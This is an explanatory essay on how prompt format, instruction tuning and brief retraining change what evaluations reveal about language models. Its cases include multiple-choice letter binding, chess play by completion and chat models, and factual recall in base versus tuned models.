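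Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated the skill of answering by letter with questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested produced the right word every time. When the colours were listed as lettered options, some models could not reliably produce the right letter, and those failures must have come from the format.

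*Answer, Assemble, Ace* also examines where in the network a model chooses the letter. The experiment ran a model on two versions of a question with the correct option in different positions, then copied the internal state at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In a tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 was enough to change its answers to colour questions to the other run's letter. This result supports treating the production of a letter as a separate step. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) likewise divides the process into deciding on an answer and binding it to a symbol.

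Training on multiple-choice questions doesn't automatically fix weak binding between option letters and their text. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models still favoured certain options after such training. The bias shrank considerably when they trained the models on the text of the options as well as the letters.

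### When a right answer competes with its synonyms

Cloze scoring needs no letters, but a correct option can score too low because it shares a fixed amount of probability with other wordings of the same idea. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition. In their example, a person wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a rare phrase, and "puddle" can win because it is a common word.

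Their remedy is to ask how much the question raises an option's probability, instead of how high the probability is. They divide it by the option's probability after a short neutral text *d*, such as "the answer is:", and take the logarithm:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid d)}$$

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.005 and 0.0001. The question doubles the probability of "puddle" but multiplies that of "whirlpool bath" by 50, so the method picks "whirlpool bath", the right answer. On OpenBookQA this method raised GPT-3's score from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag it gave 53.5%, compared with 77.2% from length normalisation. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange in themselves, so an ending's probability after neutral text is useful evidence,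 which their method removes.

Superficial changes to the options also affect cloze scores. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalization of the options, Codex lost an average of 12.4 points with cloze scoring and 1.3 points when it answered by letter.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms could have changed a result. Let *M* be the total probability of all the listed options, *P*₁ that of the most probable option and *P*₂ that of the runner-up. Synonyms cannot matter if

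$$1 - M < P_1 - P_2$$

If a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", the total for that answer would be only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be more likely. Listing the options in the prompt and adding an example or two puts most of the probability on the options, so in most cases synonyms can't change which option the model picks. But this did not reliably raise accuracy, and for some base models accuracy fell substantially. Competition between synonyms is therefore only part of the reason for low cloze scores.

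### Models that are still in training

Developers often test a model during pretraining to decide whether the run is going well, and binding may not have developed by then. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, tested OLMo-1B at ten evenly spaced points in its pretraining. When the model had to answer with a letter, its scores stayed close to chance on most benchmarks, and three examples in the prompt barely helped. Even at the last point, it scored 24.7% on ARC-Easy with letters, but 46.1% when scored by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. On four-option colour questions like those about corn, it scored 31% with letters and 97% with full answers.

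Bunn and colleagues then briefly trained each version of the model to answer lettered questions from two other datasets before testing it with letters. The final version now reached 57.9% on ARC-Easy and 51.0% on HellaSwag. Scoring full answers gave 39.8% on HellaSwag. On ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, this brief training was the only method that produced steadily rising scores during pretraining. Scores from the other methods were flat or noisy, so a developer who relied on them could have missed real progress. A simpler solution, used in the OLMES standard, is to test in both formats and keep the higher score.

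The training did not help everywhere. On PIQA, full answers still scored higher, at 73.4% against 62.4%. Scores on colour questions were nearly perfect with four options but lower with ten, probably because all the training questions had four.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning the format. The training used 32,000 questions, half of them about science, which could have taught the model some science or at least how science questions work. Training on the science questions alone gave 58.3% on ARC-Easy, while training on an equal number of commonsense questions gave 35.3%. Both sets use the same lettered layout, so the difference must come from something else, such as their subject or style. Scores also kept improving as Bunn and colleagues increased the number of different training questions to 50,000, and a layout alone should not take that many to learn. Before any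 of this training, though, the model did much better on full answers than on letters, which shows that the letter format hid knowledge.

### Does the most natural text score best?

Results for some base models fit the idea that a model does best when the test looks most like its pretraining documents. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found that OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, while two strong instruction-tuned models needed to see the options. They had no exactly matched pair of base and tuned models, so they could not tell how much of this difference was due to the tuning.

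The claim is harder to support for story endings. StoryCloze gives the model a short story and two possible endings, and scoring each ending as a continuation of the story is about as close to pretraining as a test can get. Robinson and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored higher with this cloze format (76.4%) than when it saw both endings and answered with a letter (70.8%). Codex, however, scored 84.0% with cloze and 97.4% with letters, so it gained more from seeing the two endings together than from the more natural text.

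Questions with lettered options may also resemble pretraining text, because exam papers in that format are common on the web. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues found some evidence for this when they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. In some models, the middle layers favoured A, B, C and D, and only later layers switched to the letters in the prompt. But if lettered questions and bare continuations are both familiar, we can't use familiarity to predict which format will score higher.

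The results suggest that text close to pretraining helps most when a model lacks a skill that the other format requires, as OLMo-1B lacked binding. Once a model has the skill, the extra information in a list of options can easily outweigh the advantage of natural wording. A low score on questions with lettered options is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, unless the model can also pass an easy test of binding in the same layout, such as the questions about the colour of corn.

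## Why did a completion model play good chess when chat models played badly?

Chess has produced one of the best-known gaps between a test written as a document and a test written as a chat. Slatton (2023) tried to get GPT-4, a chat model, to play at roughly a beginner's level, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even when the prompts described the board and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Then, in September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues plain text and uses no chat template. Given little more than a list of moves, it played like a good club player.

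A completion model is not necessarily a base model. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, points out that OpenAI had tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions. The comparison was therefore between two tuned models, one of which accepted plain text.

### A game record to continue

Chess players store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format with a short header and a numbered list of moves. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the square f3, and "O-O" means castling on the king's side. A prompt in the style that Carlini used looks like this:

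```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

The text stops where White's third move would come, so the natural continuation is a move. A program reads the move, gets a reply from the opponent, adds both to the record and sends the whole text back to the model. The prompt doesn't state the rules or ask for a good move. The header describes a game between two great players. Carlini thought their high ratings made little difference, but did not test this properly.

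Chat prompts put the game inside a conversation. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* used a prompt that described the model as a grandmaster playing black and asked for the next move without commentary. The user pasted the full list of moves into every message. With this prompt, ChatGPT played about as well as a decent club player would without seeing the board, although most people who tried chat models got much worse results.

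### How strong was it?

Elo ratings predict results between players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Slatton tested the model against Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable levels. The model readily beat level 4, which he put at 1700, and lost to level 5, which he put at 2000, so he estimated its rating at about 1800. An 1800 player should score 64% against level 4 and 24% against level 5. But a few games are weak evidence of a rating. Ignoring draws, an 1800 player would be only about twice as likely as a 1500 player to win one game against level 4 and lose one to level 5.

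Another user in the same thread ran a larger test, with 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also estimated the model's rating at about 1800. The model made 8,000 moves and 99.7% were legal, which leaves about 24 illegal moves, or one every seven or eight games. Carlini saw no illegal moves in at least a few thousand.

Memory of particular games can't explain the model's skill, because most chess games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded. But the skill had limits. When a user tried Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, the model suggested an illegal move on its second turn.

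Carlini also showed that the model was continuing a document rather than choosing the strongest move. When White played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move, the model copied it as Black. The move is terrible, but it is a likely continuation because people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious and their opponents often respond in kind.

Carlini's most informative experiment changed the history of a game without changing the position. A program found a legal but very strange sequence of moves that led to the same board as a real game. The model solved only about half as many positions after the strange histories. The notation, the model and the correct answers were the same, so the difference came from how plausible the moves were. Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred that the players were weak and predicted weak moves, or that the odd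 moves may have made it lose track of the pieces. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, a tester who used only the strange histories would have badly underestimated the model.

### Chess in the training data

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, which tested 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Llama 3.2 3B lost all 50 of its games, as Dataconomy (2024) reports, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did only slightly better, both as a base model and after instruction tuning. Dynomight considered four explanations:

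- Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some network designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model needs a large enough share of chess.

Two facts count against the first explanation. The one model that played well had itself been instruction-tuned, and outside OpenAI's models, base and chat versions played at about the same level.

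*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher. The filter matters because a next-token predictor learns to imitate the moves in its training data, so games between beginners would teach it to predict beginners' mistakes.

The same paper made chess puzzles resemble pretraining text by listing the moves that led up to each puzzle instead of describing the board. The model had to continue with the best move. Base models from the GPT-4 family could solve some of these puzzles without further training, and larger ones solved more. In some cases, the base models did better than models of the same size that had trained on answers from a much weaker model.

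The disclosed cutoff of 1800 applies to GPT-4, while the rating of about 1800 that users measured belongs to another model and comes from games against an engine, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, OpenAI may well have used similar data for both models. One user in Slatton's thread guessed instead that the skill came from a chess test that someone had added to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier.

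A test that gave every model the same prompt provides more evidence that data matters. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave chat models 1,000 puzzles, each with a short text description of the board. GPT-4o solved 50.1%, GPT-4 solved 19.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2%. Claude answered with an illegal move in 46.4% of the puzzles, and GPT-4o did so in 12.7%. Chess data is a plausible reason for the difference between companies, although general ability and other parts of training could also contribute.

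The poor results of other developers' base models are weaker evidence than they look. A reader of Dynomight's post objected that these models had been given an instruction-style prompt, which people don't normally use to test base models. Dynomight also found that the open models played much worse when the prompt ended with a space, as in "1. e4 e5 2. ", than when it ended with the full stop. Tokens usually include the space before a word, so a space at the end breaks the text in an unusual place. A fairer test would have given every base model a clean PGN record with a header.

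Still, a better prompt probably wouldn't have turned Llama into a club player. No wording can draw out a skill that a model never learned, and knowing the rules of chess from books and web pages is very different from predicting the moves of millions of strong games. Training on strong games isn't enough either, since GPT-4 had done so and still lost to a very weak engine when Slatton described the board to it.

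### Three examples and a repeated game

If OpenAI's chat models had learned chess but the chat format interfered, a better prompt should let them play well. Dynomight tested this in a second post a week later. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that after much experimenting with prompts, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

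Two changes helped most. One was including three examples of an input and the expected output, with legal moves. The other, which Dynomight called "regurgitation", was having the model write out all the moves so far before adding its own. Some users had already tried prompts like this with earlier versions of ChatGPT and reported being able to play full games.

A large improvement from only three examples is good evidence that the model could already play chess, because three examples can show it what kind of answer is wanted but can't teach it the game. Repeating the game probably helps by recreating the familiar document inside the chat. Once the model has written "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3." in its own turn, the text just before its move looks like a PGN file, with no template markers between the record and the move. Willison describes the repetition as a way for the model to reconstruct the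 state of the board. Both explanations could be true, and the extra tokens also give the model more computation before it moves. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to have the model write irrelevant text of the same length before each move. If its play improved just as much, familiarity would not be the reason.

The gap did not close completely. In one of the experiment's games, available on the chess website Lichess (2024), GPT-4o had both the examples and the repetition and still lost to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One game is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Willison's "almost". Later training may have weakened the skill somewhat, or the chat template may still have interfered. Giving GPT-4o's base model the plain game record would be the obvious check, but nobody outside OpenAI could do that.

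### Can training repair a bad layout?

In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, Chapman (2024) tested whether some training on the task makes the prompt's layout irrelevant for gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model. Some prompts gave the whole game as a single block of moves in the user's turn. Others split the same game into a conversation, with White's moves in one role's turns and Black's in the other's. Both layouts contain the same moves and differ mainly in the markers and line breaks between them.

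Chapman took a random point in each of several thousand games, had the model produce the next move and counted how often that move was illegal. The games came from human players, Stockfish and OpenAI's models. He also measured regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the position after the model's move than after the move Stockfish would have chosen.

Before any training, the best prompt led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst slightly more than 25%, excluding prompts that often produced something other than a move. The completion model, given a PGN record, made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. If errors are independent, a player who makes an illegal move 5% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one, compared with about 92% for a player who makes one 0.2% of the time.

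The gap in move quality was much smaller. With its best prompts, the chat model had an average regret that Chapman could not confidently distinguish from the completion model's. But he could only compare regret on positions where no model in the comparison made an illegal move, which removed many of the hardest positions. The chat model may have chosen well when it knew where the pieces were, or the remaining positions may just have been easy.

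A reminder at the end of the user's message to give the move without commentary improved play considerably. Adding Chapman's sample outputs to the instructions made play much worse, although Dynomight's examples helped GPT-4o. Chapman's samples may have hurt play partly because they were isolated moves with no game attached, and one of them, "aRxd3#", is not valid notation (it should be "Raxd3#").

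Chapman then trained the model separately on each layout by having it propose several moves and training it on the best. Training removed most of the differences among the single-block prompts, and the resulting models usually chose the same moves. The models trained on alternating turns still made more illegal moves. They also chose the same move as the trained single-block models less often than the untrained model did when given a single-block prompt, so training had not led them to play the same way. No trained model made legal moves as often as the completion model.

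Chapman concluded that a model's score after training in one layout is a very poor guide to what others could get from it in a different layout. Two commenters replied that his title was too strong. One suggested "When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities" instead, and asked how many examples he had used, whether he had tried other training settings and whether he had repeated each run. OpenAI's service may have adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which would limit what the training could change. The other commenter pointed out that training results vary a lot with the settings, whatever the layout.

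These objections are sound, and the training method has another problem: a model that plays badly in one layout will also propose worse moves to train on. A stronger test would train both versions on the same set of expert moves and keep adding examples until neither improved. Chapman's results show that a layout can hold a model back even after some training, so a single score after training isn't a safe upper limit on the model's ability, but they don't show that more training wouldn't help.

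### Chess play in late 2026

Many current chess tests give no game record. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, gives each position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists where every piece stands but not how it got there. In 2023, Carlini had to avoid FEN and look up the full game behind each puzzle, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well only when the prompt included the earlier moves. *Chess Puzzles* has 100 new positions, each with one best move, and models can write up to a million tokens before they answer. The best score was below 40% when the benchmark came out in December 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

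For comparison, five human players with ratings between 1700 and 2400 each tried 20 of the puzzles and got between 40% and 75% right. These puzzles were a little harder than average for the models, and 20 puzzles give only a rough estimate. Epoch AI released a second version of the test in October 2026, and its scores are similar but not exactly comparable.

Cheaper models' scores vary widely on the same kind of task. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a FEN position, a list of the legal moves and a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% of 559 puzzles, averaging 944 output tokens per position. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite averaged 14 tokens and solved 26.3%, and GPT-4o Mini averaged 12 and solved 5.8%. The three models that wrote long outputs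 scored highest, which suggests that reasoning helps, although the models also differ in other ways.

Ratings from full games are harder to interpret because they come from different opponents, prompts and rules for illegal moves, so they don't share a scale. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Anthropic's Claude of the benchmark with that name, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in July 2026 with an Elo of 1149. Three months earlier, the same model led the reasoning section of another leaderboard with 1869 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). If the two ratings were on the same scale, the 720-point gap would mean that the model should score about 98% against itself. According to the notes to a third leaderboard, *LLM Chess*, Elo ratings from different pools of players can't be compared. So a top rating of 1149 in 2026 doesn't mean that models have become worse since a completion model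 reached 1800 in 2023.

A rating can also depend on what is attached to the language model. In October 2026, Princeton researchers released Queen, a system that combines a small language model with a network from a chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports ratings of 2697 for the whole system and 514 for the language model without the network.

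Illegal moves remain a problem in some tests. According to the ChessBench summary, giving one Claude Opus model a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Such lists don't help every model, since Dynomight had found that they made play worse. The summary attributes the illegal moves to the design of language models and claims that they cannot reliably keep track of a board however much chess they train on. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made legal moves 99.7% of the time without a list or a board when it could continue a game record.

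## Does instruction tuning erase facts or only make them harder to reach?

Dynomight could not compare GPT-4o with its own base model, so the chess results don't show how much the later training reduced its skill. Google and Mistral have published both the base and instruction-tuned versions of several smaller models, so researchers can make this comparison for factual knowledge. Khalil and Mourad, whose Lake Victoria example appeared earlier, did so in October 2026 while competing in a contest.

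The contest tested how well language models recall facts. Each question gave a subject and a relation, such as a person's name and "city of death", and the model had to supply every correct answer. Entrants could use models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they could not look up answers or train a model on the task. Nearly a fifth of the questions had no correct answer, for example because the person was still alive. A system earned full marks on those questions by giving no answer.

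### The knowledge probe

To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad ran what they call a knowledge probe. They took about 100 questions with known answers, put each to a model in several wordings and sampled 8 to 12 answers. For questions about area, the wordings included "The area of X is" and "X covers an area of", and an answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. The probe's voted score is the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer was correct, and its ceiling is the share on which at least one sampled answer was correct.

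The table shows the results for areas. The last column comes from a later experiment with the full contest system.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned | Points lost with tuned weights, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.085 |
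| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |

The Gemma 3 27B results separate the effect of wording from the effect of training. The tuned model's voted score was 0.59 with chat questions and 0.58 with completion prompts, a difference of one question. The base model scored 0.88 on the same completion prompts. The pretraining-like format therefore recovered none of the tuned model's loss, which must lie in its weights rather than in the wording. Khalil and Mourad call this loss the "instruction tax".

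The 30-point gap can't be caused by unfamiliarity with plain text, since the tuned model did no better in the chat format it was trained on. Khalil and Mourad reported each model's score with its best wording, which they picked using the same questions they scored. This makes all the scores slightly too high, but it can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Gemma 2 27B's score fell by only 0.08 after tuning, and with 100 questions, part of that drop could be chance. Model size can't explain the smaller drop, because Gemma 3 27B is just as large. The starting score can't explain it either, because the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 12B both scored 0.72, and Gemma 3 12B fell by 0.35. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the drop depends on the particular tuning run.

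Tuning runs differ in how many new facts their data contains. In an experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned a question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the training data and correctly answered 93% of held-out questions about facts it already knew. As it began to learn new facts from the training data, its accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained only facts the model already knew. Gemma 3's tuning may have included more unfamiliar facts than Gemma 2's, but there is no direct evidence for this.

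### From the probe to a full system

For the contest, Khalil and Mourad wrote one completion template for each relation. The prompt for areas contained five finished sentences, chosen to cover the whole range of sizes, and an unfinished one. They then sampled 64 continuations and cut each off at the first line break.

Exact votes would be wasteful for numbers, because 68,800 and 69,000 are both acceptable areas for Lake Victoria. The system therefore groups the sampled values *v*ᵢ around each candidate *c*:

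$$C(c) = \{\, v_i : |v_i - c| \le 0.05\,c \,\}$$

The system picks the candidate with the largest group and returns that group's median. If the samples were 68,800, 68,000, 69,500, 59,900 and 26,600, the first three would form the largest group and the answer would be 68,800. For relations with several answers, it keeps those that recur in a large enough share of the samples. A city of death, for example, must appear in at least 40% of 128 samples. If no answer recurs often enough, the system returns nothing.

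The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 with this system, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.296. Khalil and Mourad's best system for the tuned version, which used its chat interface, scored 0.568. The base model did better on all six relations, with gaps from 0.203 for areas to 0.012 for countries that share a border. That range makes sense if tuning mostly damages facts that a model has rarely seen, because far more documents mention that France borders Spain than give the area of an obscure lake.

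However, the two systems differed in more than their weights. The chat system also had the model judge each candidate answer with a yes or no, and it combined these judgments with other signals in a statistical model. When Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system on both versions of Gemma 3 27B, the tuned weights scored 0.085 lower than the base weights. So about a quarter of the 0.116 gap between the two systems came from the interface and the rest of the procedure. Completion prompts may help the tuned model a little on some relations, even though they did not help it on areas.

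### A list test with the opposite result

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) found that tuned models recalled more than base models. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions, each with a list of three to ten items as its answer. One asks which songs that Bruno Mars both performed and choreographed were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024. Harder questions also ask for details about each item, such as who received an award. The scoring program pairs each item in the model's list with the closest item in the reference list, and another language model judges whether they match. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of reference items that the model found.

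| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9% | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 8.6% | 13.4% | 18.2% |

The two studies have no model in common, and if the loss from instruction tuning depends on the tuning run, newer models may lose less. But the tests also differ in ways that favour different models.

ListQA gave the base models an instruction and five worked examples, while the tuned models got only the instruction and the question. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran sensibly reason that a base model needs examples to understand the required format, but a page of formatting rules is much less like an ordinary document than a run of sentences about lakes. The questions also favour tuned models because the model has to apply dates and exclusions and arrange the results, as well as recall facts.

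Formatting alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The base Gemma 4 produced no list on 13.9% of questions and mixed two list styles on another 15.6%, and tuning almost eliminated both errors. If all those replies scored zero, and would have scored as well as the rest with correct formatting, fixing them would raise the base model's score from 9.1% to 12.9%, still below the tuned model's 16.0%. ListQA has a measure of recall that ignores layout, but the published comparison of base and tuned models doesn't include it.

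Sampling could matter more. ListQA scores a single reply, whereas Khalil and Mourad take the most common answer from many samples. If a base model gives the right area with a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest over many wrong figures, a single reply will be right 40% of the time, but a vote among 64 samples will almost always be right. Voting therefore helps most when a model's answers are scattered but its most common answer is correct.

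Two other differences between ListQA and the contest matter less. The contest gave credit for leaving an answer blank and ListQA doesn't, but every area question had an answer, and the tax was largest on those questions. The list format isn't decisive either, since the base model also did better on the contest's lists of award winners, although that part had only ten questions. A direct check would be to run both versions of Gemma 4 on ListQA with completion prompts and voting, and then on the area questions with a single reply.

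Both results could even hold for the same model, because tuning can make some facts harder to recall and others easier. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for such changes question by question. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training but not after it, and those that changed the other way. On multiple-choice tests, luck produces some of these changes. If a question has *k* options and the model's accuracy is *a*₁ before training and *a*₂ after, the share of questions that luck turns from right to wrong is about

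$$\frac{1-a_1}{k-1}\,(1-a_2)$$

With four options and an accuracy of 60% both times, that is about 5% of the questions. After subtracting such changes, Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses overall, larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. They caution that a loss on this measure may mean the model still has the knowledge but the test no longer draws it out.

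### What a low ceiling leaves open

Khalil and Mourad go further and conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts. They base this on the drop in the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.69, since no method of choosing between samples can recover a right answer that never appears among them.

But 8 to 12 samples are too few to show that an answer has disappeared. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* samples all miss it is

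$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model gives an answer with a probability of 5%, ten samples will all miss it 60% of the time. Even after ten misses, the answer's probability could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A 95% chance of catching an answer with a probability of 1% requires about 300 samples. The published ceilings also compare the base model's completions with the tuned model's chat answers, so the wording changed along with the weights.

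Tuning can also lower a ceiling by making a model's answers less varied. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models came fairly close to an even spread, while the tuned models strongly favoured 7 and deviated from an even spread at least roughly ten times as much.

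The same habit made them lose more often at rock paper scissors. West and Potts had each model play against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and played the move that beat its most likely choice. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. At 70 billion parameters, the base model's win rate was 15 points below its loss rate, while Meta's own tuned version had a gap of 50 points. In small poetry contests, human judges rated a base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant.

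Changing the request brought back some of the tuned models' ability to vary their answers. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one reply, every model used the numbers more evenly, and three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models came closer to an even spread than the base model. They still seldom repeated a number, although truly random sequences usually contain repeats.

Less varied answers often help on factual questions, but they can lower the score when one correct answer in several samples is enough. Suppose tuning reduces the probability of a correct answer that the model ranks second from 0.20 to 0.05. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten samples drops from 89% to 40%, though its rank is unchanged. Reduced variety can't explain the fall in the voted score, because concentrating probability on each model's most likely answers would have left those answers,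 and so the vote, unchanged. On roughly 30 of the 100 questions, a wrong answer must have become the most likely one for the tuned Gemma 3 27B.

### Facts that models hold but rarely produce

A model can prefer a wrong answer and still hold information about the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They defined knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher.

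Gekhman and colleagues compared two kinds of methods for scoring answers. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct. The internal method was a linear classifier applied to the model's internal state while the model processes a question and an answer. They trained the classifier on other questions, so it could not simply have learned the test answers.

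One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Its output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, while the classifier ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first. Across the models and relations, the classifier measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best external method, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma.

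On 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The significance of this depends on the number of wrong candidates, since random scores would put one right answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time. Recognising an answer is also easier than recalling it. Still, the result is a good reason not to conclude that a model lacks a fact because it never gives the answer, even after far more samples than Khalil and Mourad took. It doesn't show that tuning made these facts harder to reach, because the study included no base models.

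A stronger cue can sometimes bring out such facts without access to the network's internals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appears, usually about 100 words. They counted the fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it there, or usually gave the right answer to a question placed at the end of the same passage. They counted it as known only if the model also usually answered four separate questions about it correctly, two of which reversed the fact. For instance, a model might correctly say that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band first played there.

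By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The definitions enlarge this gap, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two easy tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four harder ones. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that closely followed the article's wording and questions in more natural language. So the surrounding passage seems to matter much more than familiar wording, perhaps because it also narrows the possible answers.

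This limits what the area probe can show. "The total area of X is" resembles pretraining text, but it is a weaker cue than the opening of an article about X. The tuned Gemma 3 might recover some areas if given that opening instead. Bondielli and colleagues found that tuning barely changes how models rank true and false statements, which also suggests that much of the knowledge survives, although they tested other kinds of questions.

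### Retraining as a test

Brief retraining can sometimes show whether a model still holds knowledge it seems to have forgotten. In one experiment from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on its first task fell from almost 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a second task. Brief retraining restored it to nearly 100%, or to 96% when done after training on the second task had finished. The model could hardly have relearned everything so quickly, so most of the knowledge must have survived. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

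The retraining must not teach the model the test answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem in a study of unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. They measured the result as

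$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested that left the model's other knowledge mostly intact, so most of the information was still in the weights. As a control, Deeb and Roger used the same retraining to teach a model some of a set of invented birthdays it had never seen. It then answered at most 31% of four-option questions about the other birthdays correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

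The same design could be used to study the instruction tax. A researcher could briefly train the tuned Gemma 3 27B on the areas of a few hundred lakes and islands, then test it on others. Giving the base model the same training would show how much the practice itself helps. A third run with invented places would show how many answers a model can get right just by learning typical sizes, which should be few when answers must be within 5%. Khalil and Mourad did not run such a test, and the contest rules would have barred a retrained model from their entry.

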